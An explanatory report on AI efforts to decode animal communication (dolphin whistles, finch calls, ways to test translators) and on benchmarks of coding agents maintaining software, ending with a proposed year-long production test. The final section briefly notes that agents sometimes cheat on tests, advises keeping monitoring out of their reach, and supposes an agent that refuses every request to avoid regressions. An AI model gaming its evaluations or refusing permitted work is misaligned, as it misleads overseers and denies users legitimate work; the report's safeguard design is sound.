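The remaining obstacle is that animals seem to communicate about few subjects. Yovel can imagine telling a dolphin to come because there is food, but not discussing the damage people have done to the Gulf of Mexico. More powerful AI would not help with this, because the animals may have no signals for such subjects. It might help more with the other two obstacles by suggesting better experiments, although somebody would still have to carry them out.

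Yovel therefore expects much less than the prize's sponsor. He told Ynetnews that talking to animals as people fantasise about it "won't happen". In the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (2026), Coller says he has "absolute conviction we'll crack the code by 2030".

### The 2025 winner: whistles that dolphins share

Laela Sayigh of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution led the team that won the first annual prize. Her team studies about 170 wild bottlenose dolphins near Sarasota, Florida. Each dolphin has a signature whistle, which works much like a name. Researchers have recorded the animals for four decades. They often do this by catching the dolphins briefly for health checks and attaching suction-cup microphones to their heads, a method the judges evidently accept as non-invasive.

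Kemeny (2025), in *Do these Florida dolphins have a language?*, recounts that around 2017 Sayigh noticed an unusual whistle in one dolphin's recordings and then heard another dolphin make it. The team has since found 22 types of whistle that several dolphins share and that are not any one dolphin's signature whistle. At least 25 dolphins make the type called NSWA, and at least 35 make NSWB.

To investigate what these whistles do, the team ran playback experiments, which means playing a call to animals and measuring how they respond. The researchers used an underwater speaker and filmed the dolphins with drones. Sayigh, Janik and colleagues (2024), in *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, report these results:

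| Whistle played | Trials | Response | Suggested function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dolphin's own signature (control) | 21 | Approached in 76% of the trials where the team could see the response | Making contact |
| NSWA | 8 | Swam away in all 6 trials where the team could see the response | Alarm |
| NSWB | 8 | Varied with age and sex | Query about something unexpected |

The idea that NSWB might be a query came partly from an accident during the experiments. The researchers played the signature whistles of two closely bonded males while the two were swimming together, and heard NSWB in reply, which they jokingly called the "WTF" whistle.

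The samples are small. In a later count reported in The Inertia, five of six dolphins fled from the supposed alarm whistle and seven of 19 moved away from their own signature whistle. If the two whistles had the same effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

Even if a whistle reliably affected dolphins' behaviour, its meaning would remain uncertain. Jason Bruck, a biologist outside the team, told Kemeny that a dolphin might swim away because the whistle was an alarm, gave offence, or was too loud. The preprint of *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* reports that loudness significantly affected how strongly dolphins responded. Sayigh calls the alarm interpretation a reasonable starting hypothesis.

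AI had little to do with the discovery. The researchers identified the whistles by ear and from spectrograms, which plot a sound's frequency over time. In *How dolphins communicate*, Sayigh (2026) still describes AI as a tool that may help sort the whistles in future.

Yovel admitted in The Brussels Times' *Animals-humans* that the four 2025 finalists had not really met all the criteria. He agreed that it was too early to say the animals had communicated with the researchers. The judges chose the dolphin project for its long record of natural communication, its controlled field experiments and its use of two contexts.

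### The 2026 winner: what zebra finches confuse

Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, won the second prize for work on zebra finches, small songbirds with about 11 types of call. She had spent years recording the calls and the behaviour that accompanied them. She then tested whether the birds classify the calls as she does.

Twelve finches heard calls in random order. Sanders, writing for the university, says the team drew the calls from about 8,000 recordings of more than 30 birds. A bird earned seeds by waiting for one type of call to end, and it could skip the other ten types by pecking a button. The birds rarely heard the same recording twice, so they could not succeed by memorising clips. Over 73,329 trials, they recognised every type more often than they would have by chance, and they applied what they had learned to calls from unfamiliar birds, according to *Zebra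 finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025).

Finches use a soft "tet" to keep in touch at close range and a loud honk or whistle to do so at a distance. The birds sometimes confused these calls, which sound very different, but seldom confused the "tet" with an alarm call that sounds much like it. In *Categorical and semantic perception of the meaning of call types*, Elie, de Witasse-Thezy and colleagues (2025) found that the birds confused calls with similar uses more often than the similarity of their sounds would predict. They conclude that finches have a mental representation of what the calls mean.

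Yovel and Rechavi had warned against training animals to respond, because researchers may learn little about natural communication from a trained response. Elie did train the finches to peck, but she never rewarded them for mixing up calls that have related uses, so those mistakes probably came from how the birds themselves group calls.

Machine learning helped Elie match calls with behaviour and measure how alike they sound. She says in Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches' vocabulary* that her classifier could not always separate distress calls from aggressive ones by sound alone. The finches sometimes confused that pair too, so their errors may reflect sound instead of meaning. The two contact calls are better evidence of meaning. AI contributed more here than to the dolphin study, but the meanings still came from watching and testing the birds.

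Elie's method can also cover a whole repertoire of calls in one experimental design, while a conventional playback experiment usually tests one call at a time. After 65 years of research on chimpanzees, scientists have used playback to test the meaning of fewer than half of the animals' call types, according to *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*. However, Elie's finches were sorting recordings for food, not conversing with anyone.

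### Testing a translator against the animals' behaviour

A program that turns animal calls into fluent English may be inventing everything, or it may have learned something true and added false details. The available checks catch different kinds of error. Researchers can use the translations to predict what animals will do, or play calls back to the animals. They can also run a shuffle test, which checks whether a translated conversation makes less sense when its turns are out of order.

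| What the false translator does | Predicting behaviour | Playback | Shuffle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a story and ignores both the calls and the situation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Guesses from the situation and ignores the calls | Can pass without a control | Fails | Fails if it receives only the sound |
| Recognises an alarm but invents the details | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
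| Preserves the order of the calls but invents their meaning | Fails | Fails | Can pass |

Prediction works as a test only if the researchers record the predictions in advance and compare them with a good baseline. If whales dive within five minutes of 70 per cent of their codas, a program that translates every coda as "Let's dive" will be right 70 per cent of the time without using the sound. Researchers could give a second program the time, the depth and the whale's recent behaviour, but not the sound. The calls add information only if the translator predicts better than this second program.

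Nautilus describes a study of nearly 500 elephant calls, in which a model identified the elephant being addressed three and a half times as often as expected by chance. This suggests the calls contain information about the recipient, but the rest of the message remains untranslated. In the whale example, a call that predicts a dive might mean "Let's dive", "Goodbye" or "I'm hungry".

Playback is a stronger check than observation because the researchers choose the signal. If they only observe, a predator might cause both the call and the flight. If they play the call at random times with no predator present and the animals still flee, the sound itself must be having an effect.

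Consider a translator that is supposed to produce four dolphin messages: "come here", "danger", "dive" and "who is there?" The expected responses are approaching, fleeing, diving and whistling back. In each of 20 trials a computer picks one message at random, with equal probability. An observer who doesn't know which message it picked records what the dolphin does. If the messages mean nothing to the dolphin, each trial has a one in four chance of a match, so the expected score is 5. The probability of 10 or more matches is

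P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20, k) × (1/4)ᵏ × (3/4)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20, ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 per cent. A program that makes realistic but meaningless whistles would be unlikely to score so well.

The random choice is essential because it means a dolphin that flees from every sound would match only a quarter of the time on average. If the researchers instead played "danger" in all 20 trials, and dolphins flee from half of all unexpected sounds, they would see 10 or more "correct" responses 59 per cent of the time. The researchers also need to match the loudness of the whistles and use several recordings of each one. They should test many dolphins, since 20 trials with one animal might reveal only that animal's habits. They also have to report their failures, because if a team tests 20 worthless translators, there is about a 24 per cent chance that at least one will score 10 or more.

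A score of 10 out of 20 also doesn't mean that all four messages work, since two might succeed every time and the other two never. The experiment can't confirm much detail either, because four possible responses convey at most two bits of information. A translator that renders the alarm as "a tiger shark is coming from the north" would score as well as one that renders it as "danger".

Such a result would show that a signal reliably gets a response, as a fire alarm does, but not that anyone had held a conversation with the dolphin. Each trial ends with the dolphin's first response, so the system never has to interpret a reply and choose what to say next.

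To test whether a system is conversing with an animal, researchers could compare how the animal behaves with the live system and with a recording of the system's side of an earlier exchange. The recorded calls would be equally realistic but would not depend on what the animal had just done. If the animal behaved the same way with both, researchers would have no evidence that the system's interpretation of the animal's replies mattered.

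### Judging a translation from the English alone

Playing recorded sounds to animals can harm them. In one study, male sperm whales abandoned feeding or resting dives after hearing recorded killer whales. In another, song sparrows exposed to constant predator sounds raised about 40 per cent fewer young. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, who also helped to develop the theory of translation without paired texts, cite both studies in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (2025) and ask whether researchers could judge a translator without contacting the animals.

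Their method is the shuffle test. A program translates each turn of a conversation separately, without seeing the others. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with a shuffled version and chooses the more coherent one. The researchers repeat this with ten shuffles and give the model each pair twice, swapping which version comes first. Guessing would produce a score of 0.5, and a score of 1 means the model always chose the original order.

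Translating each turn separately exposes a program that makes up plausible translations. A program that sees a whole conversation can invent a coherent story about it. If it sees only one turn at a time and ignores the sound, its sentences will have no consistent connection with their neighbours, so shuffling them will make little difference to how coherent they seem.

Paradise and colleagues tested the method on human languages, for which they could check the answers. They asked 15 language models to translate 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little training data, one paragraph at a time. They compared the shuffle scores with scores based on the English versions of the articles. The correlation was 0.54 for individual translations, but 0.96 when they averaged each model's results. The test therefore seems better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. With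 ten languages that GPT-5 had invented, the correlation across models was 0.78, but the models had received a full description of each language, which nobody can supply for whales.

A correct translation can fail the test. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that repeatedly call "I'm here. Where are you?" These calls make equal sense in any order, so even a perfect translation would score about 0.5.

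A false translation can also pass. The paper's example is a translator that recognises only the numbers at the start of each segment. According to the paper, people would easily notice this flaw by reading the output, but a similar flaw would be harder to spot in a translator for sperm whales. The whales change the length of their codas gradually, so a program could translate length as depth. Successive turns would then read like a sensible conversation about a dive, and shuffling them would spoil it, even if the whales were communicating about something else. A score above 0.5 shows that the translation preserves something about the order of the calls, but not necessarily their meaning.

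The paper also argues mathematically that observation can replace many experiments. It measures a translator's error by a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose that one recorded exchange costs 1/2,400 as much as an interactive experiment, and that each experiment supplies at most one bit of information about the right translator. With a quarter of the budget for *n* experiments, researchers could collect 600*n* recordings. With 99 per cent probability, the translator they learned from these would have a loss at most

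√((6 + 40/*n*) / 2,400)

above that of the best translator found by experiment. For large *n* this is about 0.05. The result is useful only if the loss measures the right thing. If the shuffle test supplies the loss, more recordings could lead researchers more reliably to a translator that exploits its weaknesses.

### Whether fooling an animal shows understanding

The grand prize depends on whether the animal recognises its partner as human, and animals can be easy to fool. *Hacking animal communication with AI* (2023) reports that a robot frog attracted real males. *Social familiarity strengthens neural and vocal responses to conspecific calls* reports that male zebra finches answer recorded calls, and do so more often when the caller is a familiar female than when it is a stranger. An animal can therefore respond to a partner that doesn't understand it. The finches replied less over four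 days of sessions, so a long exchange may be harder to fake than a short one.

The comparison with Turing's game is also weaker than it looks, because Turing's interrogator is trying to expose the machine, whereas a finch has no reason to suspect a trick. The judges also cannot ask the finch afterwards whether it took the machine for another finch. They can only compare how it responds to the machine with how it responds to other finches, and a small study could easily miss a difference.

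Understanding does not require deception either. In 2026 the prize committee gave Irene Pepperberg a lifetime award for her work on symbolic communication with grey parrots, which learned to use human words without having to mistake her for a parrot. An entry for the grand prize, however, would fail if the animals knew they were communicating with a human.

Clever Hans shows how a convincing exchange can mislead everyone involved. He was a German horse at the beginning of the twentieth century who appeared to do advanced arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. People tensed slightly as he tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop at that moment. His owner had not been cheating. *Talking Dogs* describes the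 "talking" dogs that followed Hans.

An AI translator could make a similar mistake. If recordings of alarm calls also contain the splashes of fleeing animals, a model might learn to recognise the splashes instead of the calls. Researchers who know which message is playing could also interpret an ambiguous movement as the expected response.

The best reply is that deceiving an animal can be useful evidence if the exchange is long and varied enough. One call can fool a frog, but a system that communicates with an animal for days in several contexts has to respond appropriately to things it could not have predicted. Requiring that the animal not recognise a human also helps exclude the cues that Hans relied on.

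Judges could make this evidence much stronger by testing whether information passes in both directions. They could hide food in one of several places and have the system communicate the location to an animal that hasn't seen it. In other trials, only the animal would know the location, and the system would have to report it from the animal's calls. Neither the animal's handlers nor the people recording the result would know the answer. If this worked repeatedly with new locations and other subjects, it would be unreasonable to dismiss it as another Clever Hans.

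A system that passed would understand the animal's signals in a practical sense, but it might not need general intelligence. If a species uses only a dozen kinds of call, a fixed table of calls, situations and suitable replies might be enough to pass. The robot bee already communicates a location, but it can do nothing else.

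## Maintaining software over time: what current benchmarks measure

A program is much easier to check than a conversation with an animal, and researchers have used this to build benchmarks for coding agents, which are AI models that use tools to edit and run software over many steps. Most of these benchmarks test one change at a time, but several from 2026 test whether an agent can keep changing the same program without gradually ruining it. Their creators want to know how far developers can rely on coding agents, and none of them calls a high score a sign of general AI.

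### What maintenance involves and why programs get worse

Maintenance is the work developers do on a program once people are using it. They fix faults, add features, and adapt the program when other software it depends on changes. They must do this without breaking what already works. A fault in which a change breaks something that worked before is called a regression. For example, an online shop might add delivery to Norway, and the change might make it charge French customers twice.

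*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of a program's lifetime cost. Maintenance also tends to become harder over time. The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied the histories of large programs and in 1980 published a set of laws about how they develop. They state that a program in use has to keep changing as the world around it changes, or it becomes less useful, and that these changes make it more complex unless somebody works to simplify it. He later added that its quality will seem to decline unless developers keep adapting it. These laws describe how software projects usually go, and enough careful work can hold off the decline.

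The decline often begins with a reasonable shortcut. A developer in a hurry copies the code that calculates delivery charges instead of reorganising it so two parts of the program can share it. A year later, a colleague corrects an error in one copy without knowing about the other. In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared such shortcuts to debt because they save time at first but make later changes harder. Developers still call the accumulated extra work technical debt.

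### Why separate tasks do not test maintenance

The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench, consists of 2,294 real issues (fault reports or requests filed on GitHub, a code-sharing website) from 12 Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code as it stood before the developers dealt with it. Evaluators then run automatic tests, hidden from the agent, to check whether its change solves the problem and leaves the rest of the program intact. Many companies report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 issues. GPT-5 solved about 75 per cent of these in 2025, and *SWE-EVO* (2025) describes the benchmark as showing signs of saturation.

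Each task begins with code that human developers wrote. The evaluators test the agent's change once and throw it away, so nobody finds out whether it would have made the next change harder. Chen and colleagues point out that a brittle fix and a clean one can pass the same tests, and that the difference appears only when the program has to change again.

Human reviewers can sometimes see the difference sooner. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them whether a person or a machine had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they approved only 68 per cent of the human solutions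 that their projects had adopted. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so current models may do better. The AI company Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark it has since built, in which more than 20 maintainers define what they would accept. That should catch more bad changes, but a reviewer still has to guess how a change will affect later work.

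Larger tasks do not solve the problem either. SWE-EVO combines all the changes between two releases of a program into one task. NL2Repo-Bench, published by Ding and colleagues in December 2025, asked agents to write an entire Python project from a description, and the best agents scored below 40 per cent. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so that score is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026 the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild even larger programs from scratch. Other researchers have instead linked tasks together, so agents must work with the code they wrote earlier.

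### Tasks built from a project's history

Each task in SWE-CI uses two versions of a real program, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) apart. The agent starts with the earlier version and has to make it pass the tests that the later version passes. Chen and colleagues took the 100 tasks from 68 Python projects on GitHub that developers had maintained for at least three years.

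One copy of a model acts as an architect, which reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements in plain language. A second copy acts as a programmer and changes the code to meet them. Only the benchmark's software may run the tests. It does so after each round and gives the architect a new list of failures, for up to 20 rounds.

The score for a round depends on how many tests the program passes. If the earlier version passes 80 tests and the later one passes 100, an agent that reaches 90 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. An agent that falls to 60 has lost a quarter of the tests that used to pass and scores −0.25. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over all N rounds:

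EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, for i from 1 to N

Here a(cᵢ) is the score of the code after round i, and a larger γ gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over four rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If every round counts equally (γ = 1), the first agent scores higher overall, 0.53 to 0.50. If each round counts twice as much as the one before (γ = 2), the second scores higher, 0.65 to 0.47. The weighting follows the ISO standard's idea of maintainability, which is how easily developers can modify software without introducing faults or making it worse.

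Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus models led, and GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu also did well. Newer models always beat older ones from the same company, but most models completed fewer than half of the tasks. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half.

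SWE-CI resembles one large task spread over 20 rounds more than it resembles 233 days of maintenance, because the goal is fixed from the beginning and the agent can read the tests that define it. It also includes only periods in which the project's dependencies stayed the same, so the agent never has to adapt to changes in other people's software, which is a large part of real maintenance.

In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at a machine learning conference under the name *EvoClaw*, new requirements arrive as the work goes on. The paper divides a project's history into milestones, each a group of commits that together achieve one goal, such as a new feature and the corrections that followed it. An AI system groups the commits, works out which milestones depend on others, and then rebuilds the program at each milestone to make sure that the tests run. The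 benchmark contains 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages.

For each milestone, the agent receives a specification averaging about 1,350 words. An AI system drafted the specifications from the developers' own solutions, and people checked that they were clear and did not give the solutions away. The agent works on the same copy of the program throughout, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has finished those that come before it. After each milestone, the evaluators test a copy of the code.

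On average, a milestone has 17 tests that the new work should make pass and 6,218 that should go on passing. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with those it breaks:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An agent that fixes 12 of 17 tests and breaks nothing scores 0.83. If it also breaks 12 of the other 6,218 tests, about 0.2 per cent, its precision drops to 0.52 and its score to 0.60.

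The table gives each model's result with the harness in which it scored highest. A milestone counts as fully resolved only if every test passes.

| Model | Score | Recall | Precision | Fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.0% | 55.2% | 37.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 47.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.9% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.9% | 40.8% | 28.0% | 6.3% |
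| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 32.7% | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 42.1% | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 37.2% | 21.6% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 45.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.2% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 8.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17.6% | 34.6% | 22.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 28.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 13.5% | 26.7% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

All these models are now at least a generation old, so the comparison between conditions is more useful than the scores. The agents could do most of the milestones individually but not one after another. When they received the developers' code at the start of each milestone, as in SWE-bench, the best scores were above 80 per cent. On the Python library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2 per cent with the developers' code to 21.1 per cent with its own.

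Deng and colleagues also tracked how results changed over a run. Recall accumulated at a nearly steady rate, which means the agents kept implementing new features, but precision levelled off because broken tests piled up. The milestones that agents fully resolved were mostly early ones. Agents did worst when they repeatedly edited the same files without running tests. Among models from the same company, those that read more of the code usually scored higher.

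### Extending a program that the agent designed

SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone both start from programs that people designed, so the agent inherits a proven structure. In *SlopCodeBench*, by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), the agent starts from an empty folder. The benchmark has 36 problems written by hand, some inspired by popular software, and splits them into 196 steps called checkpoints.

In one problem, the agent has to write a tool that searches code. The tool must handle Python files at first, then JavaScript and C++. Later it must search by the structure of the code and correct code automatically, and finally it must support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program will have to rewrite much of it. At each checkpoint the agent sees only the new specification and its own existing code, not the tests or any record of its earlier reasoning.

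Orlanski and colleagues count solved checkpoints in three ways. A strict solution passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. An isolated solution passes all the tests for the new checkpoint, even if it fails earlier ones. A core solution passes the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly.

They also measure the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, the named blocks that make up the program. Each function f has a mass:

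mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f)

CC(f) is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the fraction of a program's total mass that is in functions with more than 10 paths. A 100-line function with 20 paths has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with 4 paths each have a combined mass of 200. A program made up of all eleven functions therefore has an erosion of 0.5.

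The newest results here come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.7 and the human projects come from the original paper.

| Model (effort setting) | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (medium) | 14.8% | 29.1% | 65.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
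| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 473 human-run projects | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

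The best models have improved slowly. GPT-5.5 strictly solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra solved 32. None of the 15 models in the paper completed a single problem. The strict measure is very demanding, however, because one missed edge case at the second checkpoint can make every later checkpoint fail. Orlanski and colleagues compare agents with people on code quality but not on pass rates, so it is hard to know how well a good programmer who couldn't see the tests would do.

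In the paper, erosion rose over time in 77 per cent of agent runs and 53 per cent of the human projects. Claude Opus 4.7 let one function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, mostly by adding a branch for each new option. GPT-6 Astra has since produced code that is less verbose than the human average but still much more eroded. Agents may be learning to write less code without learning when to reorganise it. The comparison is rough because the agents wrote small new tools, while many of the human projects are large and well established.

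Orlanski and colleagues also told the agents to avoid sloppy code. With GPT-5.5, erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the strict score fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Cleaner code did not make the programs more correct, at least over three to eight checkpoints, which is some evidence against the theory that messy code makes agents fail.

### Whether messy code or unrepaired faults cause the decline

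The fall from 80 to 38 per cent in SWE-Milestone has at least two possible causes. Agents may write code that is hard to build on, as the debt comparison suggests. They may also leave faults unrepaired, so the same broken test can lower the score at successive milestones even if the agent does the new work perfectly. The first problem calls for better-organised code, and the second for repairing faults before moving on.

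In October 2026, Pan, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three changes, such as a bug fix followed by two new features, in the order the project's developers made them. Most changes are small, with a median of 17 lines in a single file.

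The agent does the second and third tasks of each episode twice, once starting from the code the developers had at that point and once from the code its own earlier changes produced. The instructions, the model and the hidden tests are the same in both runs, so a consistent difference in results must come from the starting code. The researchers first replayed the developers' changes to check that they passed the tests at every step, apart from a few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an old test fails in an agent's version, the agent's code is responsible.

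The experiment covered 1,996 pairs of runs by five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks when they built on their own work, by 5.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss ranged from 0.5 points for SE-Agent to 9.5 for Claude Code, both with the DeepSeek model. It grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third. At the first task, where both runs in a pair start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses.

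The gap was larger when success also required all the earlier tests to pass. Agents succeeded in 33.6 per cent of cases when starting from the developers' code and 19.6 per cent when starting from their own. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna, completed all three tasks with everything working in 24 per cent of episodes.

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tests before it began the new task.

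| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the agents did about as well building on their own code as on the developers'. Cases where it failed some of those tests account for about 92 per cent of the overall loss in new tasks. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from unrepaired faults, and much less from messy code.

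An unrepaired fault can cause later tasks to fail, as happened in python_unidiff, a project that reads files listing changes to a program. Claude Code had to add a way to read such a list directly from text, but its version dropped the line-ending characters. The next task was to add a closely related feature. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it found its earlier faulty method, reused it and failed.

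The evidence that messy code does harm is weaker than the evidence that unrepaired faults do. On new tasks alone, the second group lost 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 1.1, so a modest loss is still possible. The agents' code also tended to pass the earlier tests in easier episodes, where poor organisation may matter less. Three tasks may also be too few for the effects of poor organisation to appear.

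Pan and colleagues describe a scheduling program, parse_crontab, that used a function Python 3 no longer has. The developers defined a substitute once for the whole file, while the agent replaced the function only where the current task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. When newer code relied on the substitute, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests.

An "inherited failure" often meant that the agent had not finished the previous task, rather than that it had broken working software. Agents solved about 43 per cent of the first tasks on average, and the hidden tests for a failed task kept failing afterwards. In 28 per cent of cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding step. In another 26 per cent, the tests failed over missing names or mismatched interfaces, which can happen when an agent reasonably chooses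 a different name from the developers. Even so, the agents' success rate on new tasks was 4.4 percentage points lower when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, so naming cannot explain the whole effect.

The agents in SWE-Maintain also couldn't run the hidden tests, whereas a real team normally keeps its tests and runs them after every change. An agent that did the same could catch many of these faults while they were still easy to repair. It would still miss whatever the tests don't cover, as in parse_crontab.

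### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these benchmarks need a fixed answer to grade against, which rules out much of what makes maintenance difficult, most clearly the work of interpreting vague requests. Deng and colleagues had people remove ambiguities from their specifications, and Pan and colleagues had reviewers check that the instructions covered everything the hidden tests required. Without these checks, an agent could fail because the request was unclear. But real customers write requests like "the report looks wrong since Tuesday", and the maintainer has to find out which report, what is wrong with it and whether the customer has misread it.

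Current benchmarks also have no live users. A test usually begins with clean data, and evaluators can restore the code if a change goes badly. In a working product, a faulty change may corrupt thousands of customers' records before anyone notices, and restoring the old code will not repair them. Users also come to depend on behaviour that no test covers. Because nobody complains in SWE-Maintain, an agent may never learn that it left a task unfinished, which probably makes inherited failures more common there than in a real company.

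The benchmarks do not include outages, so an agent never has to notice that a service has stopped and restore it before looking for the cause. They also leave out private security reports from strangers. A maintainer has to judge whether such a report is genuine and how urgent it is, and release a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. The runs are also short. In SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus 4.6 needed less than three hours per project in Claude Code, which left little time for anything outside the project to change. Agents have also been tried on real products. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, for example, describes a failed experiment with unattended agents at the software company HumanLayer.

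Finally, the agents in these benchmarks never decide what to build. In the benchmarks that replay a project's history, the developers made that choice years ago, and in SlopCodeBench the researchers made it. A maintainer regularly has to refuse a popular request because it would make the program harder to use, or remove an old feature that isn't worth the work of maintaining. The agents never have either option, because they can score only by carrying out the next task.

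## Running a production codebase unaided for a year: how the test could be set and scored

A production codebase is one that real users depend on. Running one unaided for a year would test a system on much of what the benchmarks leave out, including handling vague complaints, serving live customers and deciding what to build. But the task as stated is still too vague to score, because two people could watch the same year and disagree about whether the system had passed.

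### Setting the terms

The test could use an online booking service for dentists, with 300,000 lines of code and 4,000 paying clinics. The service relies on other companies' software for card payments and text messages. Few people could know a program of this size thoroughly, and its customers would notice if it broke. A finished program with hardly any users would be a poor choice, since an agent could leave it alone for a year and pass.

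A year includes events that a shorter run might miss, such as a change in tax rules or the retirement of an old payment system. It also gives early shortcuts time to cause trouble. Michael Truell, head of the coding company Cursor, warned in Fortune (2025) that if nobody looks at the code while AI keeps building on "shaky foundations", "things start to kind of crumble".

A year of work is also far longer than the tasks evaluators have measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. A full-time job takes about 1,800 hours a year. Companies now replace their leading models every few months, so the organisers would have to decide whether the system may switch to a newer model partway through. If engineers have to adapt the harness to the new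 model, that counts as human help.

The budget should cover computing and outside services and be close to what a human team would cost. Otherwise a company could spend $50 million to show that AI can do work a human team would do for $1 million.

For the booking service, reasonable pass marks might be:

| Measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| Outages | Less than 9 hours in the year, or 99.9% availability |
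| Regressions | No more per completed request than the human team causes |
| Security | A fix within 7 days of a report of a serious flaw |
| Work completed | At least 90% of what the human team completes, as customers judge it |
| State of the code at the end | New engineers need at most 10% longer to make ten standard changes than they need in the human team's version |

The agent should have to meet all five, because some are easy to meet alone. An agent that refused every request would cause no regressions. One that rushed through every request might leave code that nobody else could maintain, so engineers should try to change the code afterwards. The organisers should also keep the monitoring out of the agent's reach, since agents sometimes cheat on tests.

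The human team could run a second copy of the service from the same starting code. The organisers would assign each clinic to one of the copies at random and send both the same core list of requests. Good teams have outages too, so without this comparison it would be hard to know whether four outages in a year meant bad work. The organisers would also have to decide whether the human team may use AI. A team with coding assistants would be harder to beat, but the comparison would be more realistic.

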